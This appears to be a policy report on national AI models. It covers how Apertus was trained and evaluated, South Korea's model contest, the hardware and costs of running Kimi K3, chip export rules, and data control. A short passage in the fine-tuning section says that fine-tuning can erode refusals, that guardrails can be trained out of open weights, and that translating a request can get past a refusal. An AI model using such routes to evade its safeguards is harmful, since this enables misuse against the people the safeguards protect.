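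State archives also hold text that a model should not repeat word for word. The Swiss team left about 2% of the tokens out of the error calculation, always the same ones in a given passage, so that the model never learned the whole passage. This worked on test passages that the model had seen up to 128 times. It failed on much-copied works such as the Bible and the US Constitution, because copies with different line breaks had gaps in different places and together gave the model the full text. Government forms and standard letters also exist in thousands of nearly identical copies, so a ministry should not rely on this method to keep their contents private.

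### Fine-tuning and the base's safeguards

After continued pretraining, the model can write the national language but does not reliably follow instructions. The team then trains it on example requests with good answers. Often the model also generates several answers to one request, and the team trains it towards the answer chosen by people or another model. Few languages have enough such examples, so teams translate English ones or use a stronger model to generate new ones. Translations bring in foreign assumptions, and some companies' terms forbid using their models' output to train a competitor. The Apertus team collected examples in 149 languages and dropped those without a permissive licence.

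Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken the base model's safeguards. Refusals depend on the same weights as the model's other abilities, so further training can erode them too. If a ministry trains the model on thousands of exchanges in which the assistant always helps, it may also become more likely to help with a harmful request. Hernández-Cano and colleagues did not try to make Apertus resist jailbreaks, because users can train guardrails out of published weights anyway. They left that job to filters around the finished service, but removed toxic text and personal data before training to reduce the danger.

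Another weakness is that developers do most of their safety training in English, and it carries over poorly to other languages. Attackers can sometimes get past a refusal just by translating the request, so a national model might refuse a request in English but comply with the same request in the national language. A team can reduce this risk by including refusals in the national language in its training examples.

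The choice of base model also affects safety. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests on which lower scores are better, the Swiss researchers measured 10.6 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, 31.9 for Apertus 70B and 38.8 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A team that builds on Llama therefore has more safeguards to add than one that builds on Qwen, though careless fine-tuning could remove more of the protection Qwen already has.

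Some national projects fine-tune for reasoning rather than for language. In September 2025, the university MBZUAI and the technology company G42, both in the United Arab Emirates, released K2 Think, which they made by training Qwen2.5 to work through difficult problems step by step. consensusdrift calls it a flagship sovereign model on a Chinese base, released months after the Emirates joined Stargate. For the second version, in early 2026, the university replaced Qwen with K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model it had trained itself. A state can thus start by adapting a foreign model, learn the later stages of training, and switch to its own base once it can make one.

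### Testing in the national language

A team that tests only what it hoped to improve will miss damage to the model's other abilities, so it needs to test the national language, the base model's original skills, and refusals in both languages. Translated American tests are a poor guide because they mostly measure whether a model knows American facts in Polish. The Swiss researchers wrote their own test, SwitzerlandQA, with questions about Switzerland in English and the four national languages.

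Trials in a real service reveal things that exam questions do not. Ibrahim reports that Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tried Apertus in ZüriCityGPT, a search tool that answers residents' questions. Version 1.5 gave more useful answers than its predecessor and was more likely to decline to answer when it lacked information. Liip cares most about whether the sources support every part of an answer, and on this measure the model still trailed commercial ones. It gave one wrong answer about Zurich's population partly because the search component had failed to select the most recent source. Liip has not yet used Apertus in work for clients.

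### What training costs

A simple rule gives the computing that a training run needs:

**operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

For each token, the model uses every weight in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, which accounts for 2 of the 6 operations. Calculating how to correct the weights takes about twice as much work, which accounts for the other 4.

Training a model the size of the larger Apertus, with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The Swiss team's more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10²⁴. Continued pretraining of a 32-billion-parameter base on 100 billion tokens, about the scale of a Qwen-based SEA-LION, takes 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁹) = 1.9 × 10²² operations, less than 1/300 as many.

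The Apertus run used about 6 million GPU-hours, so each GPU completed about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. South Korea's science ministry estimated that renting GPUs for one team in its national AI contest would cost about 40 billion won, or $30 million, for six months, according to a Korean news report on the ministry's briefing (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*). If each team gets about 1,000 GPUs, which is the most plausible reading, a GPU-hour costs about $6.80.

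| | Training from scratch (70B, 15 trillion tokens) | Continued pretraining (32B, 100 billion tokens) | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²² | 9.4 × 10²⁶ |
| GPU-hours at the Apertus rate | 5.6 million | 17,000 | 840 million |
| Rent at $6.80 an hour | $38 million | $120,000 | $5.7 billion |
| Share of GPT-6 Astra's computing | 1/150 | 1/49,000 | 1 |

These rents are probably too high. The Korean price is for Nvidia's B200, which is rated at more than twice the speed of the Swiss chips, so renting B200s could halve the bills. OpenAI also used newer chips and probably paid much less per hour than a short-term customer would. The ratios between the columns are more reliable than the dollar figures.

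The rule applies only to a run in which nothing goes wrong. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say their figure of 6 million GPU-hours excludes failures, downtime and model loading time. They estimate that a well-prepared team could repeat the run in about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, which would cost $60 million at the Korean price. They also tried a less precise number format that ran 26% faster, but after about 300 billion tokens the model's errors jumped and they had to go back to an earlier copy.

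Computing is a minor expense for a team that adapts a model. With 64 rented GPUs, the team could finish the continued pretraining in 11 days for less than the yearly cost of two good engineers. Most of its budget would go to people who collect text, write examples and test the results.

A mixture-of-experts model takes less computation to train than its size suggests because it uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the rule counts only those. South Korea's A.X K1, from the telecommunications company SK Telecom, has 519 billion parameters but uses 33 billion at a time. According to CNAS, the company trained it on about 10 trillion tokens in 73 days, with between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 GPUs. That works out at 2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the Apertus figure, although A.X K1 has seven times as many parameters. Parameter counts therefore exaggerate some gaps between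 national models and their rivals, probably including the one between most from-scratch models and Kimi K3.

### What Switzerland got from training its own model

Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 GPUs, so Switzerland did not have to buy a machine for it. The report on version 1.5 names about 130 people.

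The team used only openly available text, and if a website's owner had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, it also deleted that site's text from earlier crawls. The data covered 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the text was not in English. A government can check these choices because the team published its data, code and intermediate copies of the model. Teo told Ibrahim that giving up some data also makes a developer's model somewhat less capable.

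The project also taught Swiss researchers things they would not have learned by adapting an existing model. The larger model improved less than they expected near the end of the run, and they suspect they had set the learning rate too low. They had no time to test other values at full scale. A laboratory that has made this mistake can avoid it in the next run if its staff stay.

For the second release, Xu and colleagues continued training the 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion more tokens instead of starting over. By the rule, that took 8.4 × 10²³ operations, or 13% of the original run. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can process images, sound, and four times as much text at once. It scores higher than the first version on nearly every test. The team plans to release Apertus 2.0 in 2027.

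When CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 of Apertus, Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models". By September, people had downloaded the models more than four million times. Downloads are a poor measure of use, but the project's community lead told Ibrahim of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derivative models. Ticino, for instance, uses Apertus to translate official documents.

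### South Korea's contest

South Korea, which is richer than most of the states considered here, set a much higher goal. In June 2025, it launched a contest to build a national model that performs at least 95% as well as the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The government chose five teams, supported them with GPUs and data, and planned to eliminate some at each stage.

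The government wanted models trained from scratch, but a dispute soon broke out over what that meant. The internet company Naver had entered a model whose image-reading component used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver argued that the component was standard and that the model's core was its own. The science ministry decided that the entry was not independent enough and dropped Naver in January 2026. Another contestant, Upstage, was accused of deriving its model from one of Z.ai's. It showed its training records in public, and the accuser apologised.

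Hardly any model is entirely home-made. Apertus uses a tokenizer from Mistral and training software from Nvidia, but CNAS counts it as a model trained from scratch. Naver's borrowed component carried little risk of a foreign supplier withdrawing or changing it, since Alibaba could not take back a copy that Naver already had. The stricter rule makes more sense if the aim is to build skills, because a team that borrows a part does not learn to make it. Upstage's case also suggests that a state should ask its developers to save training records and intermediate copies of their models, because without them a developer would struggle to prove where its weights came from.

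The ministry added a new team, Motif Technologies, and eliminated it in August. Motif had scored highest on the Intelligence Index, a set of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, with 47 against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The company objected to the decision. Benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, expert ratings for 35 and user ratings for 25, and officials said that Motif had done worse on usability. Some critics suspected that contestants had tuned their models to the tests, but 안 reports that Artificial Analysis found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

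The other three teams advanced to the third stage, and the government expects to choose two finalists in February 2027, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. The contest may matter less by then, because the government plans to start a separate frontier project in March with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment, which companies must match. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won of this would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and the rest would pay for training data. The existing contest would shift to models for particular industries.

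Ten thousand GPUs is about a tenth as many as OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, although South Korea's would be newer. The new project aims to compete with the leading Chinese open models, which anyone can already download. If it succeeds, the main benefit of spending billions of dollars will be that South Korea doesn't have to rely on Chinese companies to keep publishing their models. That may be worth the money to a country with large electronics and defence industries.

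### Where national models do better

Although it is Swiss, the first Apertus scored no higher than an American model on knowledge of Switzerland in the results that Hernández-Cano and colleagues published. All three models in the table are the versions fine-tuned for conversation, and higher scores are better.

| Test | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwitzerlandQA (knowledge of Switzerland) | 67.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
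| INCLUDE (regional knowledge in 44 languages) | 58.2 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 73.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Hendrycks MATH (competition mathematics) | 30.8 | 60.3 | 67.8 |

The Meta and Alibaba models were older than Apertus and about the same size. Neither was built for Switzerland, but both had broader general knowledge, which included knowledge of Switzerland. Their lead over Apertus was smallest on Swiss knowledge and widest in mathematics and programming. The Swiss researchers note that most of the models they compared had additional training in those two subjects.

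Apertus translated Romansh, a national language of Switzerland in which little text exists, better than Llama 3.3 did. On BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, Apertus scored 44.7 and Llama scored 35.6 when translating from the standard written form of Romansh into German. Both scored much lower when translating from German into Sursilvan, a regional variety of Romansh, with 15.2 for Apertus and 11.9 for Llama.

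These results suggest that a national model helps most with languages that large developers neglect. Languages such as Polish and Korean have a lot of online text and many paying customers, so general models already handle them well and improve with each release. Even the Romansh result might not last, because Llama 3.3 dates from 2024 and a late-2026 frontier model could well translate Romansh better than Apertus does.

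A national model can also be good enough at a narrow task that users choose it for other reasons. Artificialy, a company in Ticino that builds AI systems for clients, told Ibrahim that it often prefers Apertus for translation between the Swiss national languages and for sensitive documents. The company does business with Apertus, so it is not a neutral judge, but it also said that even version 1.5 falls short of other open-weight models at agentic work, in which a model carries out a multi-step task on its own. One of the company's managers estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

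## The hardware and cost of running a large open model

A state pays for training once but pays to run a model for as long as anyone uses it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was the first open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. It is so expensive to run that a state that can afford it can afford to run almost any other open model.

### How a model answers a request

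A model first reads the prompt, which includes the question, any attached documents and the earlier conversation. The chips can process thousands of the prompt's tokens at once, so the speed of reading depends on how fast they do arithmetic. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips have to fetch the weights from memory again, and they do very little arithmetic with each weight. The speed of writing therefore depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can fetch from memory per second. This is one reason output costs more than input. Moonshot AI charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to its *Kimi K3* (2026).

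If a hundred people are waiting for answers, the chips can fetch the weights once and write a token for each person. A server costs nearly as much per hour with one user as with a hundred, so the cost per answer falls steeply as more people share it, but each person waits longer. *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports measurements showing that each Nvidia B300 GPU handled 7,855 tokens per second when every user received 30 per second, but only 2,027 when every user received 200.

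Each conversation also takes up working memory, because the model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens instead of calculating them again. *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), by LMSYS, which develops software for running models, reports that a conversation with K3 on eight GPUs needs about 54 megabytes on each GPU, plus 27 kilobytes for every token. A short exchange of 5,000 tokens takes about 190 megabytes, and one that includes a 100-page report takes about 1.9 gigabytes. In one test, the eight GPUs had room for 1.5 million tokens, enough for 300 of the short exchanges or 22 of the long ones. LMSYS raised this to 12.2 million by dividing the stored results among the GPUs instead of copying them to each.

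Long documents are expensive for a model to process. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's AI chips in late 2025 could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second if they ran a model like K3's predecessor, depending on how long the requests were.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Kimi K3 divides most of its parameters into groups called experts, with 896 in nearly every layer. A small component called a router picks 16 of them for each token, and two more experts process every token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion, or just under 4%. At two operations per active parameter, K3 needs about 208 billion operations per token, compared with 5.6 trillion if all its parameters were active.

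This design saves arithmetic but not memory capacity. The router might send the next token to any expert, so the machine has to hold all of them in memory. The design also saves less bandwidth when the server is busy, because different tokens use different experts. If the router picked experts at random, 200 tokens processed together would use 97% of the experts in each layer.

K3 is too large for any single chip, so engineers spread its experts over many chips, which must constantly exchange results. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated K3 on 192 arrangements of chips and networks and found that communication took 89.4% of the time on average. Some of those arrangements were deliberately poor, but the result helps explain why Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 closely linked accelerators (GPUs or other AI chips).

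### Quantisation

Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits. Developers usually train with 16 bits per parameter, which allow 65,536 values, while 4 bits allow only 16. To limit the rounding error, K3's format divides the parameters into blocks of 32 and gives each block its own scale. The 16 values can then cover a narrow range in a block of small numbers and a wide range in a block of large ones. The software company Red Hat reports in *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025) that it cut the memory needed for an earlier Kimi model by about 75% by converting the parameters from 16 bits to 4.

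Rounding a model's weights can make it less accurate. Moonshot reduced this loss by rounding K3's weights to 4 bits during its later training, so that the model learned to work with the rounded values. A ministry that rounds a different model's weights after training does not get this benefit. It should test the rounded model in the national language, since an English test could miss a loss of accuracy in that language.

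### Fitting Kimi K3 into memory

The memory for a model's weights follows from its size:

**memory for weights (bytes) = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8**

For K3 at 4 bits, this gives 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes. At 16 bits, it would be 5.6 terabytes.

The download is larger, at 1.56 terabytes, according to Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). The scales add a quarter of a bit per parameter, bringing the total to about 1.49 terabytes. Moonshot also left some parts of the model at higher precision, including the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones.

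A B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 2.3 terabytes. Loading the model file leaves about 740 gigabytes for conversations and the software. The older B200 has about 180 gigabytes, so eight of them cannot hold the file. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published by the developers of vLLM, another program for running models, therefore lists eight B300s or sixteen B200s as the minimum. vLLM's deployment guide recommends several servers for real traffic.

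Older chips can run K3 but are poorly suited to serving many people. Hyperstack, which rents out GPUs, ran it on 32 of Nvidia's H100s for $64 an hour. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* (2026) compared the H200, a later version of the H100, with the GB300, a B300-generation GPU that Nvidia links in racks of 72. The H200s could handle only about one session at a time, and a million tokens cost $4.85, compared with 5 to 22 cents on the GB300s.

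Even on new chips, a single user gets far less speed than the memory could deliver. Generating each token normally requires reading K3's active weights, which take up more than 100 gigabytes because the attention weights alone account for about 72. Eight B300s can together read about 64 terabytes per second, enough for about 600 tokens per second, but vLLM measured 111 on eight GB300s. Much of the remaining time goes to exchanging results between chips and starting thousands of small operations. vLLM tripled the speed to 331 tokens per second by using a small model to predict the next few tokens and K3 to check them all at once. LMSYS found that this helps less on a busy server, where checking wrong predictions takes time away from other users.

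Adapting the model takes more hardware than the minimum needed to run it. LMSYS trained a small set of added weights for K3 on 64 GB300s and left the original weights unchanged. After 12 hours of training, the model solved 23 of 30 competition mathematics problems under a tight limit on answer length, up from 13. At the B300 rental price in late November, the run would cost about $8,000. A ministry could afford that, but it would also need access to 64 linked GPUs.

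### Buying, powering and renting the machines

Leicht's estimates for an allied frontier laboratory imply that each chip uses about 1.8 kilowatts and costs roughly $92,000–100,000, including its share of the data centre. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, the cost per chip would be about $70,000.

A minimal K3 server with eight GPUs would then cost $560,000 to $800,000 and draw about 15 kilowatts. At an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run it all year would cost $19,000. A 64-GPU system, the size Moonshot recommends, would cost $4.5–6.4 million and use about $154,000 of electricity a year. Power is a small part of the total cost, though a city data centre may still have difficulty supplying it.

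Spread over four years, the purchase price and electricity come to $2.30 to $3.10 per GPU-hour. SemiAnalysis' July 2026 prices for the B300 are similar, at $2.26 for the largest cloud companies and $3.00 for retail customers.

Renting has since become much more expensive. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of a B300 at $10.85 an hour on 28 November. At that price, nine to thirteen months of continuous rent would pay for the chip and its share of the data centre. Long contracts are probably cheaper, but supply is short for everyone. *直击英伟达财报电话会* (王 and 谭, 2026) reports that customers were renewing leases on Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, for up to twice the original price.

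A state needs a building ready before the hardware ships. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company charges its customers the same prices but checks before shipping that they have funding and a site that can take the equipment. The newest generation, Vera Rubin, was already shipping in volume when she spoke. It will probably lower the cost per token, but it will also make a B300 bought today look dated before its four years are up.

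### Why idle machines are expensive

A machine's hourly cost is nearly the same whether people use it or not:

**cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the machines ÷ millions of tokens actually served per hour**

SemiAnalysis estimates that running K3 on a B300 costs $0.10 per million tokens, which is not comparable to the $15 Moonshot charges per million output tokens. SemiAnalysis counts input and output together and assumes that the machine is never idle. Its test replays the sessions of AI coding agents, which keep resending the same growing text. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* (2026) explains that the machines already have most of each request stored and do not have to recompute it. Moonshot charges only $0.30 per million tokens for that kind of input.

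Officials with separate questions would repeat much less text. LMSYS reached 2,633 tokens per second per GPU, input and output together, in an arrangement of 32 GPUs tuned for volume. A more cautious assumption for office work is 2,000, or 7.2 million tokens an hour, though the true figure could be half or double that. At full use, an owned GPU at $3 an hour then costs 42 cents per million tokens. Utilisation, the share of capacity that people actually use, changes the result:

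| Hourly cost of a GPU | At 10% utilisation | At 70% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| $3 (owned) | $4.17 per million tokens | $0.60 per million tokens |
| $10.85 (rented, late November 2026) | $15.07 per million tokens | $2.15 per million tokens |

Moonshot's service costs $5.40 per million output tokens, assuming four input tokens for each output token. A state that owns its machines pays slightly less than that at 10% utilisation and one-ninth as much at 70%. A state that rents machines at the November price needs about 28% utilisation to match Moonshot's price.

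### A civil service of 200,000 people

A government plans to give K3 to all 200,000 of its civil servants and makes these assumptions:

- Each official makes ten requests per working day on average, for 220 days a year.
- A request has 4,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, including the reasoning that K3 writes before it answers.
- A fifth of the day's requests arrive in the busiest hour.
- K3 writes 50 tokens per second for each user, so an answer takes about 20 seconds.

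This makes 2 million requests and 10 billion tokens a day. In the busiest hour there are 400,000 requests, but since each takes 20 seconds, only about 2,200 are in progress at any moment. The system has to process about 556,000 tokens per second during that hour, which takes 278 GPUs at 2,000 tokens per second each. Four racks of 72 GPUs provide 288. The racks would cost $20–29 million, including their share of a data centre, and draw about half a megawatt.

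Over the year, officials would use only 12% of these machines' capacity, because offices are empty at night and at weekends. The cost of each self-hosted option in the table includes $1.5 million for ten engineers.

| Option | Cost per year | Per official |
|---|---|---|
| K3 on 288 owned GPUs | $9.1 million | $45 |
| K3 on 288 GPUs rented at the November price | $28.9 million | $144 |
| K3 through Moonshot's service | $11.9 million | $59 |
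| Claude Fable 5 at its launch price | $39.6 million | $198 |
| A 36-billion-parameter open model on 16 owned GPUs | $1.9 million | $10 |

Owning the machines would be slightly cheaper than using Moonshot's service, but the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the assumptions. If each GPU's throughput were only 1,000 tokens per second, the government would need twice as many GPUs and would pay $16.6 million. Longer reasoning would raise the cost of both options. vLLM warns that K3 "thinks a lot before it answers", and if the average output were 3,000 tokens, Moonshot's bill would rise to $25 million and the government would need more GPUs.

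Prices are also moving against self-hosting. Kress said that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May, while B300 rents had risen by more than 60% since the chip's launch. A government that buys tokens can also get discounts for repeated text and for work that can wait. Doubleword, another company that hosts K3, charges $1.50 per million input tokens for results within 24 hours, half its normal price, according to its *Kimi K3* price list. Saving money is therefore a weak reason to self-host K3 for office work. Control is a better reason, and in this example it costs little or nothing extra if the state can buy the chips.

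The government could lower its cost per token by using the hours of low demand for non-urgent work such as translating archives. It could also share the machines with universities, hospitals and companies, or pay a domestic company to host K3 for all of them. Because the weights are open, a company can host the model without the developer's help. Umans AI's *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how the company began serving K3 on the day of its release, using only the public download and free software. The state would have less control over a domestic host than over its own servers, but it could switch to another host and keep the same model.

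### When a smaller model is enough

The last row of the table is based on a model from *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models. The model has 36 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active. At 4 bits it needs 18 gigabytes, so it fits on a single GPU and leaves plenty of memory for conversations. It has a twenty-sixth of K3's active parameters. If speed scales with active parameters, 11 GPUs could handle the same civil service and 16 would leave some spare, so the engineers would cost more than the machines.

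Such a model would be worse than K3 at long or difficult tasks, but many civil service requests are for summaries, translations and standard letters. If the government sent nine requests in ten to the small model and the rest to K3, it would need about 48 GPUs in all and pay about $2.8 million a year, including the engineers. It would also need a reliable way to tell which requests are difficult.

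Some models closer to K3 in ability are also cheaper to use. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* cites an Artificial Analysis comparison in which the open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 cost $0.04 and $0.32, both far less than K3. A ministry should therefore test the cheaper models on its own work first and pay for the largest one only where it does noticeably better.

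### Chips, software and replacements

Even a state that hosts its own model depends on whoever supplies the chips, and every GPU in the examples so far is an American design. In SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3* (2026), the MI355X from AMD, the main American alternative to Nvidia, served K3 at $0.26 per million tokens, compared with $0.10 for Nvidia's B300. Buying from AMD makes a state less dependent on Nvidia, but the chips are still subject to American export law.

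The software also ties a state to the chip's maker. Programs for running models, such as vLLM, are open source, but they rely on a software layer from that maker, CUDA for Nvidia and ROCm for AMD. vLLM's *Kimi K3* deployment guide specifies a recent version of CUDA and a recent Nvidia driver. A state that lost access to updates could keep running its current model, but it might be unable to run a new one or fix a security flaw.

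If the supply of chips stopped, the installed ones would fail one by one over several years. In the civil-service example, the machines are mostly idle outside office hours, so losing a tenth of them would do little more than slow answers at the busiest time. The state could buy a tenth more GPUs at the start as spares for $2–3 million. Spares would not solve the longer-term problem that new models tend to be designed for new chips.

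### The US chip rule of 2025

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that would have rationed advanced chips across most of the world. It divided countries into three tiers. The United States' 18 closest partners could buy almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically nothing. Every other country faced a limit of roughly 50,000 advanced GPUs from 2025 to 2027, though its government could negotiate for more.

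Canada was in the top tier, while Switzerland, Singapore and Poland were in the middle one. Neither Poland nor Switzerland had much reason to expect a middle-tier placement, since Poland belongs to NATO and Switzerland trades heavily in high technology with the United States.

The limit would have hurt national training projects and large data centres more than ministries running open models. An order of up to about 1,700 GPUs did not count towards it, and the civil service in the example needs 288. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights.

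On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The rationing never took effect, but the middle-tier countries had spent four months planning around it and had no say in the rule or its withdrawal. A state that buys chips over a decade has to expect several such reversals.

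### Malaysia and Huawei's chips

Huawei is the main alternative to American-designed chips. On the day the Trump administration withdrew the rule, the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls, because Huawei had probably used American technology to design or make them. The department soon softened this to a warning that using the chips risked a violation, but any government considering Huawei still had reason to worry.

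Six days later, on 19 May, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, launched what she presented as a national AI system, with DeepSeek's model running on Huawei's Ascend chips. She said Malaysia would be the first country to use servers with these chips on a national scale and would have 3,000 of the chips by 2026. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, cited the announcement as evidence that China was already competing to supply the world's AI.

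The next day, Teo's office told Bloomberg that it was retracting her remarks about Huawei, and gave no reason. Malaysia's trade ministry described the project as a private venture that the government had neither developed nor endorsed. Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

Washington got this result without blocking a shipment or imposing a penalty. Malaysia is a major site for data centres with American chips, and it had much more to lose from a dispute with Washington than it could gain from 3,000 Huawei chips. The dispute was over the chips, not the Chinese model, which Malaysia could also have run on Nvidia's hardware.

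Huawei's chips have since become a more credible technical option. In December 2026, DeepSeek said the Ascend 950 already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). DeepSeek was describing its own system, but live traffic is a harder test than a demonstration. The company also published its inference code, so other operators will not have to solve the same software problems from scratch.

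For a mid-sized state, Huawei's chips would mainly be useful as a second source of supply. Huawei has to serve a large Chinese market with limited production, so it may have few chips to export. A state that relied on it entirely would depend on Beijing instead of Washington for replacements, and would also risk American retaliation. A state that tested its models on both Huawei and American chips would at least know how long a switch would take if one supplier cut it off.

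## What running a model locally does for data control

A state that runs a model on its own machines can keep its documents in the country, even if the chips came from abroad. How well this protects the documents depends on who operates the machines, which courts have power over that operator, and what other systems the model can access.

### One document in three set-ups

A tax inspector needs a summary of a 20-page file on a company that may be hiding income abroad. The file names the informant.

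If the inspector uses a closed American model through its API, the text travels over the internet to the developer's servers. Encryption protects the text on the way, but the servers must decrypt it before the model can process it. An employee with enough access, or an intruder, could then read the informant's name. Developers commonly keep requests and answers for a few weeks to investigate misuse, though large customers can often get a contract that rules out storage. The developer can also change or withdraw the model, and its government can order it to do so, as it did in June 2026.

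Courts can override a developer's deletion rules. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect API customers whose contracts ruled out storage.

The ministry could instead rent GPUs in a data centre that an American cloud company runs inside the country, and load an open-weight model onto them. The file then stays in the country, and the model's developer never sees it. The ministry decides what the software running the model logs. The cloud company records who used its machines and when, and because it controls the hardware, its administrators could in principle copy what is in memory. The company could also close the ministry's account, but the ministry could then load the same weights somewhere else.

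In the third set-up, the model runs in the ministry's own server room, on a network with no connection to the internet. Only people with accounts on that network can reach the file. Nobody abroad can alter or stop the model, and a foreign prosecutor would have to ask the ministry's own government for the file.

| | Foreign API | Foreign company's cloud region in the country | Self-hosted on a disconnected network |
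|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the file | The ministry and the developer | The ministry and, in principle, the cloud company | The ministry |
| Whose courts can demand it | The developer's home state | The cloud company's home state and the ministry's own | The ministry's own |
| Who keeps logs | Mainly the developer | The ministry for content, the cloud company for usage | The ministry |
| Who can change or stop the model | The developer or its government | The ministry can change it; the cloud company can stop the machines | The ministry |

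The developer's nationality matters much less once the weights are on the ministry's disk. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, warns that DeepSeek's app sends users' data to China. A downloaded copy of DeepSeek's model does not do this by itself, because weights are only numbers. Any outside connection would have to come from the software around them.

### The CLOUD Act

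Renting machines inside the country may not protect data from US legal demands. Under the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act of 2018, a provider under US jurisdiction must comply with such demands for data that it controls, wherever the data is stored. Congress passed the Act while the Supreme Court was considering Microsoft's argument that a US warrant did not reach emails it stored in Ireland.

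To get the contents of the tax file under the Act, American prosecutors would normally have to persuade a judge that it probably contained evidence of a crime, then serve a warrant on the cloud company. The company could object that handing over the file would break another country's law, and the judge would weigh the two states' interests. The judge could also forbid the company to tell the ministry about the warrant. Under European data protection law, a foreign court order is not enough on its own to justify handing over personal data, so the company might have to break one law or the other. Intelligence agencies work under separate surveillance laws, with much less public scrutiny.

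Such demands for foreign governments' data seem to be rare. In June 2025, Microsoft's legal director in France told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French public data in this way, but said it had not happened. Governments still worry about it. Chatham House cites a Canadian white paper from November 2025 warning that foreign legal claims put the country's control over its own data at risk. Chatham House adds that China requires companies storing data in its jurisdiction to give the state access, so a Chinese cloud would not solve the problem. A ministry should worry most about files that American investigators would want, which could include the tax file if the company does business in the United States.

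### Ticino's translation tool

The Swiss canton of Ticino chose to self-host a model for translation. The canton works mainly in Italian, while most of Switzerland works in German or French. Its staff also translate languages such as Romanian and Ukrainian. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* explains that employees could already use online tools such as DeepL but had to remove any personal details from sensitive documents by hand.

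The local company Artificialy fine-tuned the smaller Apertus model, which has 8 billion parameters. It trained the model on increasingly selective sets of translations and finished with human translations and human feedback. The tool runs on GPUs in the canton's own data centre. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take 16 gigabytes, so a single GPU can hold them.

Artificialy's benchmark produced these scores:

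| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Apertus 8B before fine-tuning | 90% |
| Llama Scout (Meta) | 91.4% |
| Apertus 70B | 92% |
| Apertus 8B after fine-tuning | 94% |

Fine-tuning put the small model ahead of one almost nine times its size. But the company that built the tool also ran the test, and only the smaller model had been trained specifically for translation. The published comparison includes neither DeepL nor a frontier closed model, so it does not show what the canton gave up. CNAS cites Ticino as a government that accepts a less capable model in return for domestic control. Apertus may be less capable in general, but on this task it outscored the only foreign model tested.

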